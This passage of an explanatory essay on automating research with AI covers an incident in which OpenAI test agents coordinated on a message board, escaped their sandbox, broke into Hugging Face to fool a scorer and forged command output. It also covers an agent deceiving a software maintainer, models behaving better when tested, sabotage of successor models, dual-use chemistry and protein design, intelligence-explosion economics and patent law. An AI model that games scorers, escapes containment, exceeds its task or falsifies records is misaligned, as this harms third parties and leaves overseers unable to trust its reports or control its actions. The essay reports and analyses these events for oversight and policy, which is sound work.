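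The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR and the researcher counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The agents found a way onto the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using exposed login details and unreported flaws.

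According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. After reconstructing about 17,600 actions, Hugging Face's investigators thought instead that the agents were trying to steal the answers, and OpenAI also emphasises the search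 for solutions.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the flag it had calculated and passed, so the attack could not have improved any score.

| | Battery maker | OpenAI's hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| What the institution wants | A battery that works for ten winters | A measure of how well a model can attack software |
| What it asks for | An electrolyte that keeps its charge at −20°C | Use this flaw to retrieve the flag |
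| What it scores | Voltage after one night in the cold | Whether the flag is correct |

METR's conclusion is probably the best supported, because its investigators read the agents' chains of thought as well as their actions. But they had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They could not run the main model. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says that its report explicitly notes any removal important to the conclusions.

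Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. An institution that tests agents one at a time would not see this behaviour.

The agents also interfered with the records of their own work. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, contain false command output, although the cases METR found were small trials. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts were separate from those logs. Either way, an institution that relies on provenance records has to keep the recording software where the agent cannot change it.

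### Six weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The dates in OpenAI's technical report bear this out:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store in this way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
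- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

A day later the agents had a new board. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster, which set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI compared the stolen login details with those that Hugging Face had already replaced, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

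OpenAI then shut down the test, locked away the research model and stopped training it. It has since restricted internet access from its research computers, put risky code inside stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, and spent more on software that monitors agents' chains of thought. It has also centralised its response to incidents. This may be the most useful change, because the people who investigated the crash in July were not the people who saw the message board in May.

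OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events, but rare events become likely when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of discovering how to leave messages, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. Once one agent had left a message, the others only had to find it. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products cut this sort of behaviour by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments. This should reassure a customer with 10,000 agents less than one with ten, because each additional agent is another chance for the behaviour to occur.

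The new controls have not prevented every escape. According to a lawsuit that California filed in November, an agent got out of its sandbox on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports the state's claim, which no court has tested, that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagrees with the many headlines that described the agents as rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that it did so by cheating.

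Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She also argues that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. Lawfare similarly describes the company's apology as an advertisement. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word “rogue” attributes human qualities to software and hides the important questions.

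The warnings before July support much of Khlaaf's case. OpenAI had already seen agents escape when it restarted the test with the package store still connected to the internet. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the company should probably have cut the test off completely from the outside world.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls it misleading to say the agents did not go rogue, because people will conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe while pursuing the goal its makers gave it rather than one of its own.

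How to fix the failure matters more than what to call it. If the failure was one of containment, better sandboxes and managers who respond to alerts would fix it. If the training also produced agents that cheat when they are stuck, they would still cheat inside a perfect sandbox. OpenAI would have avoided the break-in, but it might still have had false test scores.

Containment is also harder for ordinary research than for a hacking test. A company can disconnect the test from the internet, but an automated analyst has to search the web, open company records and perhaps send orders to a supplier. Safety therefore depends more on how the agent behaves when its task turns out to be impossible. The institution can help by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as full marks for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done.

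The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has had the same problem as OpenAI. During tests there, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to Techdirt, the agent invented several people and used them to persuade a real maintainer of the project to approve the code. No sandbox can prevent an agent from deceiving strangers once it is allowed to write to them.

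A third view is that such accidents are normal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that stalled about 10% of the machines on the internet. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, and the essay argues for building similar capacity now instead of banning experiments. The term "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that even flawless management cannot prevent some failures of complex systems. Better emergency response seems worthwhile whoever was at fault. But Perrow's argument does not excuse OpenAI, whose management was far from flawless. He also thought society might do better to redesign or abandon some complex systems.

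### When the invention is the danger

A research system that follows its instructions perfectly can also produce something terrible, if that is what its user wants. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm.

Drug companies predict which molecules would poison people so that they can avoid them, but the same predictions can easily be used to find poisons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers at one company demonstrated this for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their program designs possible drugs and normally marks down the toxic ones, but they made it favour toxicity. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

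Nobody made any of the new molecules. Only a computer model evaluated them, so some of the 40,000 may be harmless, and others may be unstable or impossible to make. The experiment is strong evidence that a well-meaning team can repurpose its tool to design toxic molecules in an afternoon. It is only weak evidence that anyone could build a weapon with the tool, because making even a known chemical weapon is difficult and a longer list of candidates does not make it easier.

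An important safeguard in biology is that many companies that sell custom DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. AI programs that design proteins might defeat this check, because they can produce a protein whose sequence looks unfamiliar but which may still work like the original. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues redesigned dozens of hazardous proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions.

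The researchers told the suppliers of the software before publishing and helped to repair it. Afterwards the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. These were again computer predictions, since nobody made the hazardous proteins. The repair was possible because a relatively small number of companies do the check, and they could all update their software. The software will need more repairs as design programs improve, and it doesn't help when a company does not screen its orders.

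### The trial with 153 novices

Someone who knows what to make still needs the laboratory skill to make it. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether language models can supply that skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them a series of biology tasks similar to steps in making a virus. About half could use language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

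Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

This is good news, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the models' effect from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

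Another limitation is that participants used models available in mid-2025. Much stronger models produced the mathematical results of late 2026, though a model that is better at mathematics may not be better at helping someone keep cells alive in a dish.

Developers' own assessments from 2026 are more worrying. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups to cause harm, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict the trial, because a novice who gets advice still lacks nearly everything else, while a well-resourced group already has trained staff and equipment, so advice may be what it lacks.

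A company that assesses its own model has reasons both to play down a danger and to exaggerate the model's abilities. When OpenAI says its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, outsiders can compare the claim with what happened at Hugging Face. Nobody can check a claim about biological weapons as directly without doing something far too dangerous. The most useful new evidence would come from another trial with harmless tasks, newer models and several hundred people, some of them trained biologists.

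### When the system controls a laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, reward hacking can cause physical harm. If the battery maker's system gets a better score by warming the chamber, it might overheat the cells and start a fire. OpenAI could rebuild its package store in a few days, but a fire can do irreversible damage.

The company could tell the system not to exceed a certain temperature, but then safety depends on the same software that gets a higher score from a warmer chamber. A cut-off switch wired to the heater is better, because it works whatever commands the software sends. The thermometer that produces the score should also be separate from the controls the system can adjust. Someone should be able to stop the whole laboratory without waiting to find out why an alarm went off.

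An automated laboratory could also help a person who wants to make something dangerous. The program that Urbina and colleagues switched from avoiding toxicity to seeking it could not test its predictions, but a laboratory could. The laboratory would also do work that novices find hard, since a robot measures out liquids the same way every time. If most people in the trial were stopped by the handwork, access to robots could matter more than a better chatbot.

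Today's robots can do only what people have equipped them to do. A-Lab's powder-mixing robots could not grow a virus, whatever software controlled them. People still have to install and repair the machines and buy the materials, some of which sellers restrict. Cells also take days to grow, however fast the software runs. Making enough of a substance to hurt many people requires different equipment from making a sample.

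These barriers would be weaker for a customer who could rent a well-equipped laboratory over the internet. The laboratory's owner would control the materials and could refuse an experiment, as a DNA company can refuse an order, but only if it checked who the customer was and what the experiment would make.

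## What changes when the research delegated is AI research?

AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, could speed itself up because its results can be used to do more research. A better electrolyte doesn't help the battery maker find the next one. But if a team of agents finds a way to run language models with less computation, the company can adopt it almost at once and run more agents on the same computers, and those agents may find the next improvement sooner.

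The feedback loop from automating AI research could also slow to a stop. Better software provides more automated researchers, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The idea-production equation shows which effect is stronger.

### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a given amount of computing. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the company buys no more computers. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many automated researchers, so research effort S grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

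Ȧ/A = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

In both cases below, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. In the fast case β is 0.5, so λ/β is 1.5 and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. In the slow case β is 1, so λ/β is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% longer.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Fast case (λ/β = 1.5) | Slow case (λ/β = 0.75) |
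|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

In the fast case, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in just over six years. No real quantity grows this way, so the equation must stop applying at some point, and much of the disagreement is about how soon.

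A high ratio is not enough by itself to make progress take off in this way. With λ at 1, the ratio for computer chips is 5 by Bloom and colleagues' figures, yet progress in chips never took off, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip designers.

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty, and the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacles, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about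 18 months.

### Too few chips and slow experiments

Automated researchers also need to run experiments, which use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

If researchers and computing for experiments matter equally, and the amount of computing is fixed, effective effort grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers then raises effective effort by only 41%. In the fast case, this square-root relationship halves the ratio from 1.5 to 0.75, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.

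Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing that experiments need. If each experiment needs half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many. But this helps only if small experiments show what will work in very large models. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether experiments have to grow this way.

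Time is another limit, because training a leading model can take three months or more, while the tenth doubling in the fast case takes only two and a half months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each pass through the loop rapidly approaches zero.

He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming vertical. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and the improvement is twofold in the first generation, threefold in the second, fourfold in the third, and so on. The first year's four generations would multiply efficiency by 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120, and the second year's by 6 × 7 × 8 × 9, or 3,024. Ord's result rules out the most extreme curve, but growth this fast would still give a government little reason for relief. Companies can also improve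 a model repeatedly after its main training, which shortens the loop, though it is unclear how far they can take this.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures of how much of their own research they have automated. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

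*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This measures input, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. OpenAI's newest public model at the time of its September announcement, GPT-6 Astra, still failed some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

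Anthropic uses a scale of six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic rates over 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

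Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If those models tend to overstate what agents did, 26% is too high. If that tendency changed between versions, the trend would be unreliable too. The figure also measures work rather than progress, and agents can lead a project that produces nothing useful. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, agents did all the engineering, but the human judges rejected both results.

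A better measure would be whether AI is making the models themselves improve faster. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". They also cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems probably contributed. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since Anthropic may also have had more staff and chips, and agents do best on well-specified tasks.

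### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to answer this from public data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that software has to become about 15% more efficient to gain one point. They assume that λ/β is 1, because both software efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. Each point gained must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

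The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' output. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

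So the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet, but the margin depends heavily on the value assumed for λ/β. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. At 1.9, 9% would already be enough.

The answer is still more likely to be "not yet", for two reasons. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers are also only one input to research, so making them four times as fast does not make research four times as fast.

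The return from each point is probably rising, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do that if the agents were useless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out that the loop will sustain itself in the near future.

### The warning of 28 September

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site Infocom.

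They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that it could be large because AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. The leading companies employ thousands, but once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single company's computers could support the equivalent of millions.

According to the paper, benefits such as medical cures would arrive years or decades early, but dangers would arrive early too, and in some fields the defences would lag behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A small lead in AI could also become a decisive one, so a government that expected its rival to gain such a lead might attack first.

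The argument about oversight applies even without explosive progress. People who leave the research process lose the chance to notice faults, and eventually the expertise to fix them. Suppose an engineer who prepares training data reads a few hundred examples a day. She might notice that the grading program gives full marks to answers that report a test that was never run. If agents prepare the data and grade the answers, it may be that no person reads the examples. Even if her successor did read them, he might miss the fault because he has never prepared data by hand.

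Companies have a strong incentive to remove the need for human input. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for it. Without that wait, sessions would be about five times as fast if nothing else slowed them down.

People already review little of what agents do inside Anthropic. The company's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If ten of the flagged transcripts revealed the same serious problem, a random choice of 50 would include at least one of them only 0.5% of the time. In practice, other AI systems filter the flagged transcripts first, so whether people see the problem depends largely on how well those systems filter. These figures presumably leave out engineers who read what their own agents produce, so they understate how much people see.

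Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report:

- how much of their AI research is automated, and how fast AI is improving
- how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers
- where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and who oversees them
- incidents involving AI systems used inside the company.

Cunningham and colleagues name the division of spending among the biggest unknowns in their calculation. Pachocki and Clark ask governments to consider demanding figures that their own companies could publish now. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, and Anthropic did not reply to Infocom's sources.

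### Why progress might not explode

The best sceptical argument is that the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 count gains that depended on more computing as software progress. Over the same years, the computing used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the algorithms behind the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms work mainly at large scale, a company that stops adding computers will soon stop benefiting from new algorithms.

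In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals the amount of computing multiplied by software quality, but software quality above the amount of computing adds nothing. With computing at 10, improving the software from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving it further, from 10 to 1,000, leaves capability at 100, however many automated researchers work on it.

This is a strong reply because the prediction of a tenfold speed-up depends on the number in dispute. It doesn't prove that the true ratio is below 1. A company could test whether it is by randomly giving some research teams more people or agents and others more computing, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice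 the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Progress may also speed up only in some kinds of work. Agents are good at problems with a quick, clear score, such as making a program run faster on a chip. But a program that already uses half the chip's capacity can at most double in speed, so some of these gains will eventually stop. The judgment needed to pick a worthwhile question might barely improve. AI companies could then report large gains in efficiency while a drug company that rents their models notices little difference.

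Forecasters have been cautious about acceleration. In August 2025, a small group of experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the earlier ones, because automating all of AI research does not guarantee that it speeds up.

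New data may not settle the dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that optimists and sceptics start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side could interpret the same data as support for its own view. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research next year and the company's models improved no faster, a sceptic would conclude that computing power was the bottleneck, while an optimist could answer that the 40% Claude didn't lead was holding progress back.

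### When AI systems do the safety research

Safety research studies whether an AI system does what its developers intend, and how to correct it if it doesn't. If agents speed up the rest of AI research, people doing safety research by hand will probably not keep up, so automating it is attractive. Chan and colleagues mention automated safety research as one reason the dangers could turn out smaller than they fear.

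In an April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues had AI systems work autonomously on a safety problem, and the systems found better solutions than human experts had. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Progress on this problem is easy to score. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model gets 84% when it trains on the weak model's answers, the training method has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. An agent can try hundreds of methods and score each one this way.

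In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had corrected ten target failures. Fixing known failures is useful, and people can test for them before and after the repair. The result provides much less evidence about failures that nobody has identified, which are the ones a safety team most needs to find.

Such work is harder to judge when the system under study resembles the one studying it. The battery maker's cold chamber tests a recipe the same way whichever program proposed it. In safety research, one model might propose a repair to its own successor, write the test and grade the result. If the two models learned from much the same data, they may share a fault, and the first may not mark it as one. Co-Scientist's judges have a similar weakness, but a laboratory can eventually test their top-ranked drug on cells.

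A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of safety tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate will be 1%. A repair that cut its misbehaviour in ordinary tasks to 1% could produce the same figure. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model trained to misbehave.

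Models like Hacker-Opus can also help test how well an automated researcher finds faults in other models. People could plant known faults in several models, some unrelated to the automated researcher and some nearly identical to it, and count how many it finds in each. If it found nine in ten of the faults in the unrelated models but only four in ten in its near-copies, the company would know not to let it examine its successor alone.

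Pistillo and colleagues' worst case is deliberate sabotage. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could corrupt the training of its successor or falsify the tests, and the successor could do the same to the next model more skillfully. They call this a misalignment cycle and label their diagram of it "illustrative". Still, some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident experimented with false command output, so a company cannot assume that its agents will not tamper with the evidence.

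People still approve the most consequential steps, such as the release of a new model, but they will rely on the safety report to decide. If AI agents chose the tests, ran them and wrote the report, they could have largely determined the decision before anyone reads it.

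## Who owns the results, and who answers for the mistakes?

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the applicant has to publish how the invention works. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field, and the application must name the inventor.

The inventor is normally the first owner of an invention, though employees usually sign their rights over to their employer. If a chemist at the battery maker invents an electrolyte, her name goes on the patent and the company gets the income. If no person invented it, the company has nobody to acquire the right from, because a machine cannot own property or sign a contract.

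### DABUS in two courts

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this rule by applying in many countries for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashes in an attention-getting pattern. He said that his AI system, DABUS, had invented both by itself. He named it as the inventor and claimed the patents as its owner.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against him in August 2022, relying mainly on the wording of the patent statute. The statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being, and elsewhere uses "himself or herself". The judges therefore saw no need to consider what inventing is. They expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

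The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler, in December 2023. It held that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a person. Thaler had argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, much as a farmer owns a cow's calf. The court answered that this principle covers physical things, and an invention is not one. It left Parliament to decide whether machine-made inventions should be patentable. It said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool.

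Neither court tested whether DABUS had worked alone, so the rulings are no evidence that a machine can invent. They also matter less to companies than reported in the headlines, because a company can nearly always name a person as the inventor. It is harder to determine how much that person must have contributed to qualify.

### A chemist picks from a list

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) uses conception as the test for inventorship. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be so clear that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive further research. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

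For AI-assisted inventions, the US patent office in February 2024 borrowed a test that courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors. It now says the test applies only among people. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, that can supply ideas without becoming inventors. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the change to President Trump's order on AI and describes the result as "pro-patent, pro-AI".

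Suppose the battery maker's chemist asks a research system for an electrolyte that works at minus 20 degrees. It returns 20 recipes. She picks the seventh, it works on the test rig, and the company applies for a patent in her name.

Before she saw the list, she had only a goal, so she had not conceived the invention. Afterwards she had a complete recipe in mind, but she had taken it from the list. The guidance does not settle whether this makes her the inventor. One could argue that it does, because the patent office treats the system as a tool and courts have long let inventors use other people's ideas. The opposing argument is that conception means forming the idea, and she only recognised a good one.

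Her position would be much stronger if she had noticed that the seventh recipe would thicken in the cold, replaced one of its solvents and worked out the new proportions herself, because the final recipe would then include a specific change she devised. If an engineer had suggested the solvent, the old test for joint inventors would apply. Each would need to have contributed something significant, and explaining what everyone in the field already knows would not count.

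The patent office presumes that an application names the right inventors, so her patent might well be granted either way. The danger comes later, if she sues a competitor and it asks to see the system's logs. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed. The best time to do that is before anyone knows which recipe will be valuable.

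Companies that file for a patent abroad first can usually keep that filing date in the United States, which matters if a competitor files in between. But the USPTO will not accept the earlier date if the foreign application names only an AI system as inventor. South Africa, whose patent office checks only formalities, granted Thaler a patent on such an application in 2021, with DABUS as the inventor. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the American one must list only the person.

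### When a routine search makes an invention obvious

Even with a human inventor, an invention can be patented only if it was not obvious. American law does not deny a patent because of how an invention was made, so a machine search can lead to one just as a sudden insight can. But courts judge obviousness from the standpoint of an imaginary person with ordinary skill and, presumably, ordinary tools. If those tools come to include machine search, more inventions may count as obvious.

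A chemist who can test 50 mixtures a year would probably never find the one good recipe among 10,000. If every battery company rents a system that ranks all 10,000 overnight, and the good recipe is always near the top, an ordinary chemist would find it within days. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal campaign, has argued that as inventive machines become standard, courts should make patents correspondingly harder to get. Taken far enough, this would leave very little to patent.

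It does not have to go that far. A company might find a recipe only because it trained its model on private records of failed cells, which an ordinary competitor does not have. A high rank also does not prove that a recipe would work, especially in chemistry, where predictions often fail.

Patent examiners could test a claim by taking a system that was available on the filing date and giving it the same problem ten times. If it proposed the claimed recipe nine times, the claim would look weak. But the examiner would already know the answer, and a small hint in the request could lead the system to it.

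### Change the law, leave it or keep the recipe secret

Supporters of patents for machine-made inventions say such patents would reward people who build inventive machines and would get the results published. They also argue that the present rule tempts companies to exaggerate what their employees did. The last point seems right, and the problem will become more serious as employees do less.

The argument for leaving the law alone is that patents are an expensive way to encourage inventions that are cheap to produce. A patent lets its owner charge more for 20 years, which makes sense if nobody would otherwise pay for the research. But if a system can produce a candidate for a dollar, the expensive part is testing, and governments can protect that separately. For example, American law gives the maker of a genuinely new drug five years' protection against most generic applications that rely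 on its trial data, whether a person or a machine designed the molecule. If the law changed, a company with enough computing power could also try to claim thousands of compounds before anyone else looked at them.

For now, leaving the law as it is seems better, because someone usually does enough testing and adjusting to qualify as an inventor. That would change if valuable inventions with no human inventor became common and companies responded by keeping them secret.

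They can already do so through trade secrecy, which needs no inventor and no application. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can last forever, but it does not stop a competitor from discovering the information independently or working it out from the product. The battery maker's rivals could buy a cell and analyse the liquid inside. They would find it harder to work out the temperature at which the company mixed it, so secrecy suits a manufacturing process better than a formula.

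Secrecy leads other researchers to repeat failed experiments. If five companies each spend $2 million testing the same useless additives, four of them could have saved a total of $8 million had the first published its results. Patents do not solve this, since nobody patents a failure. But a patent does disclose what worked, so competitors can start improving on it before the patent expires.

### Who discovered the jumbotrons?

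On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude's job was to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

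In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. An agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. They resembled those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's laboratory found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, but nobody has established what the system, which Anthropic called ART, does.

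The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the features surrounding it, including the repeats and an extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 in very large viruses called jumbo phages. He and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years. He says they recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same public experiment that Claude later used.

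The group had not published any of this in a journal, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the jumbotrons. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says that Claude also had access to the laboratory's shared folders and to emails with collaborators.

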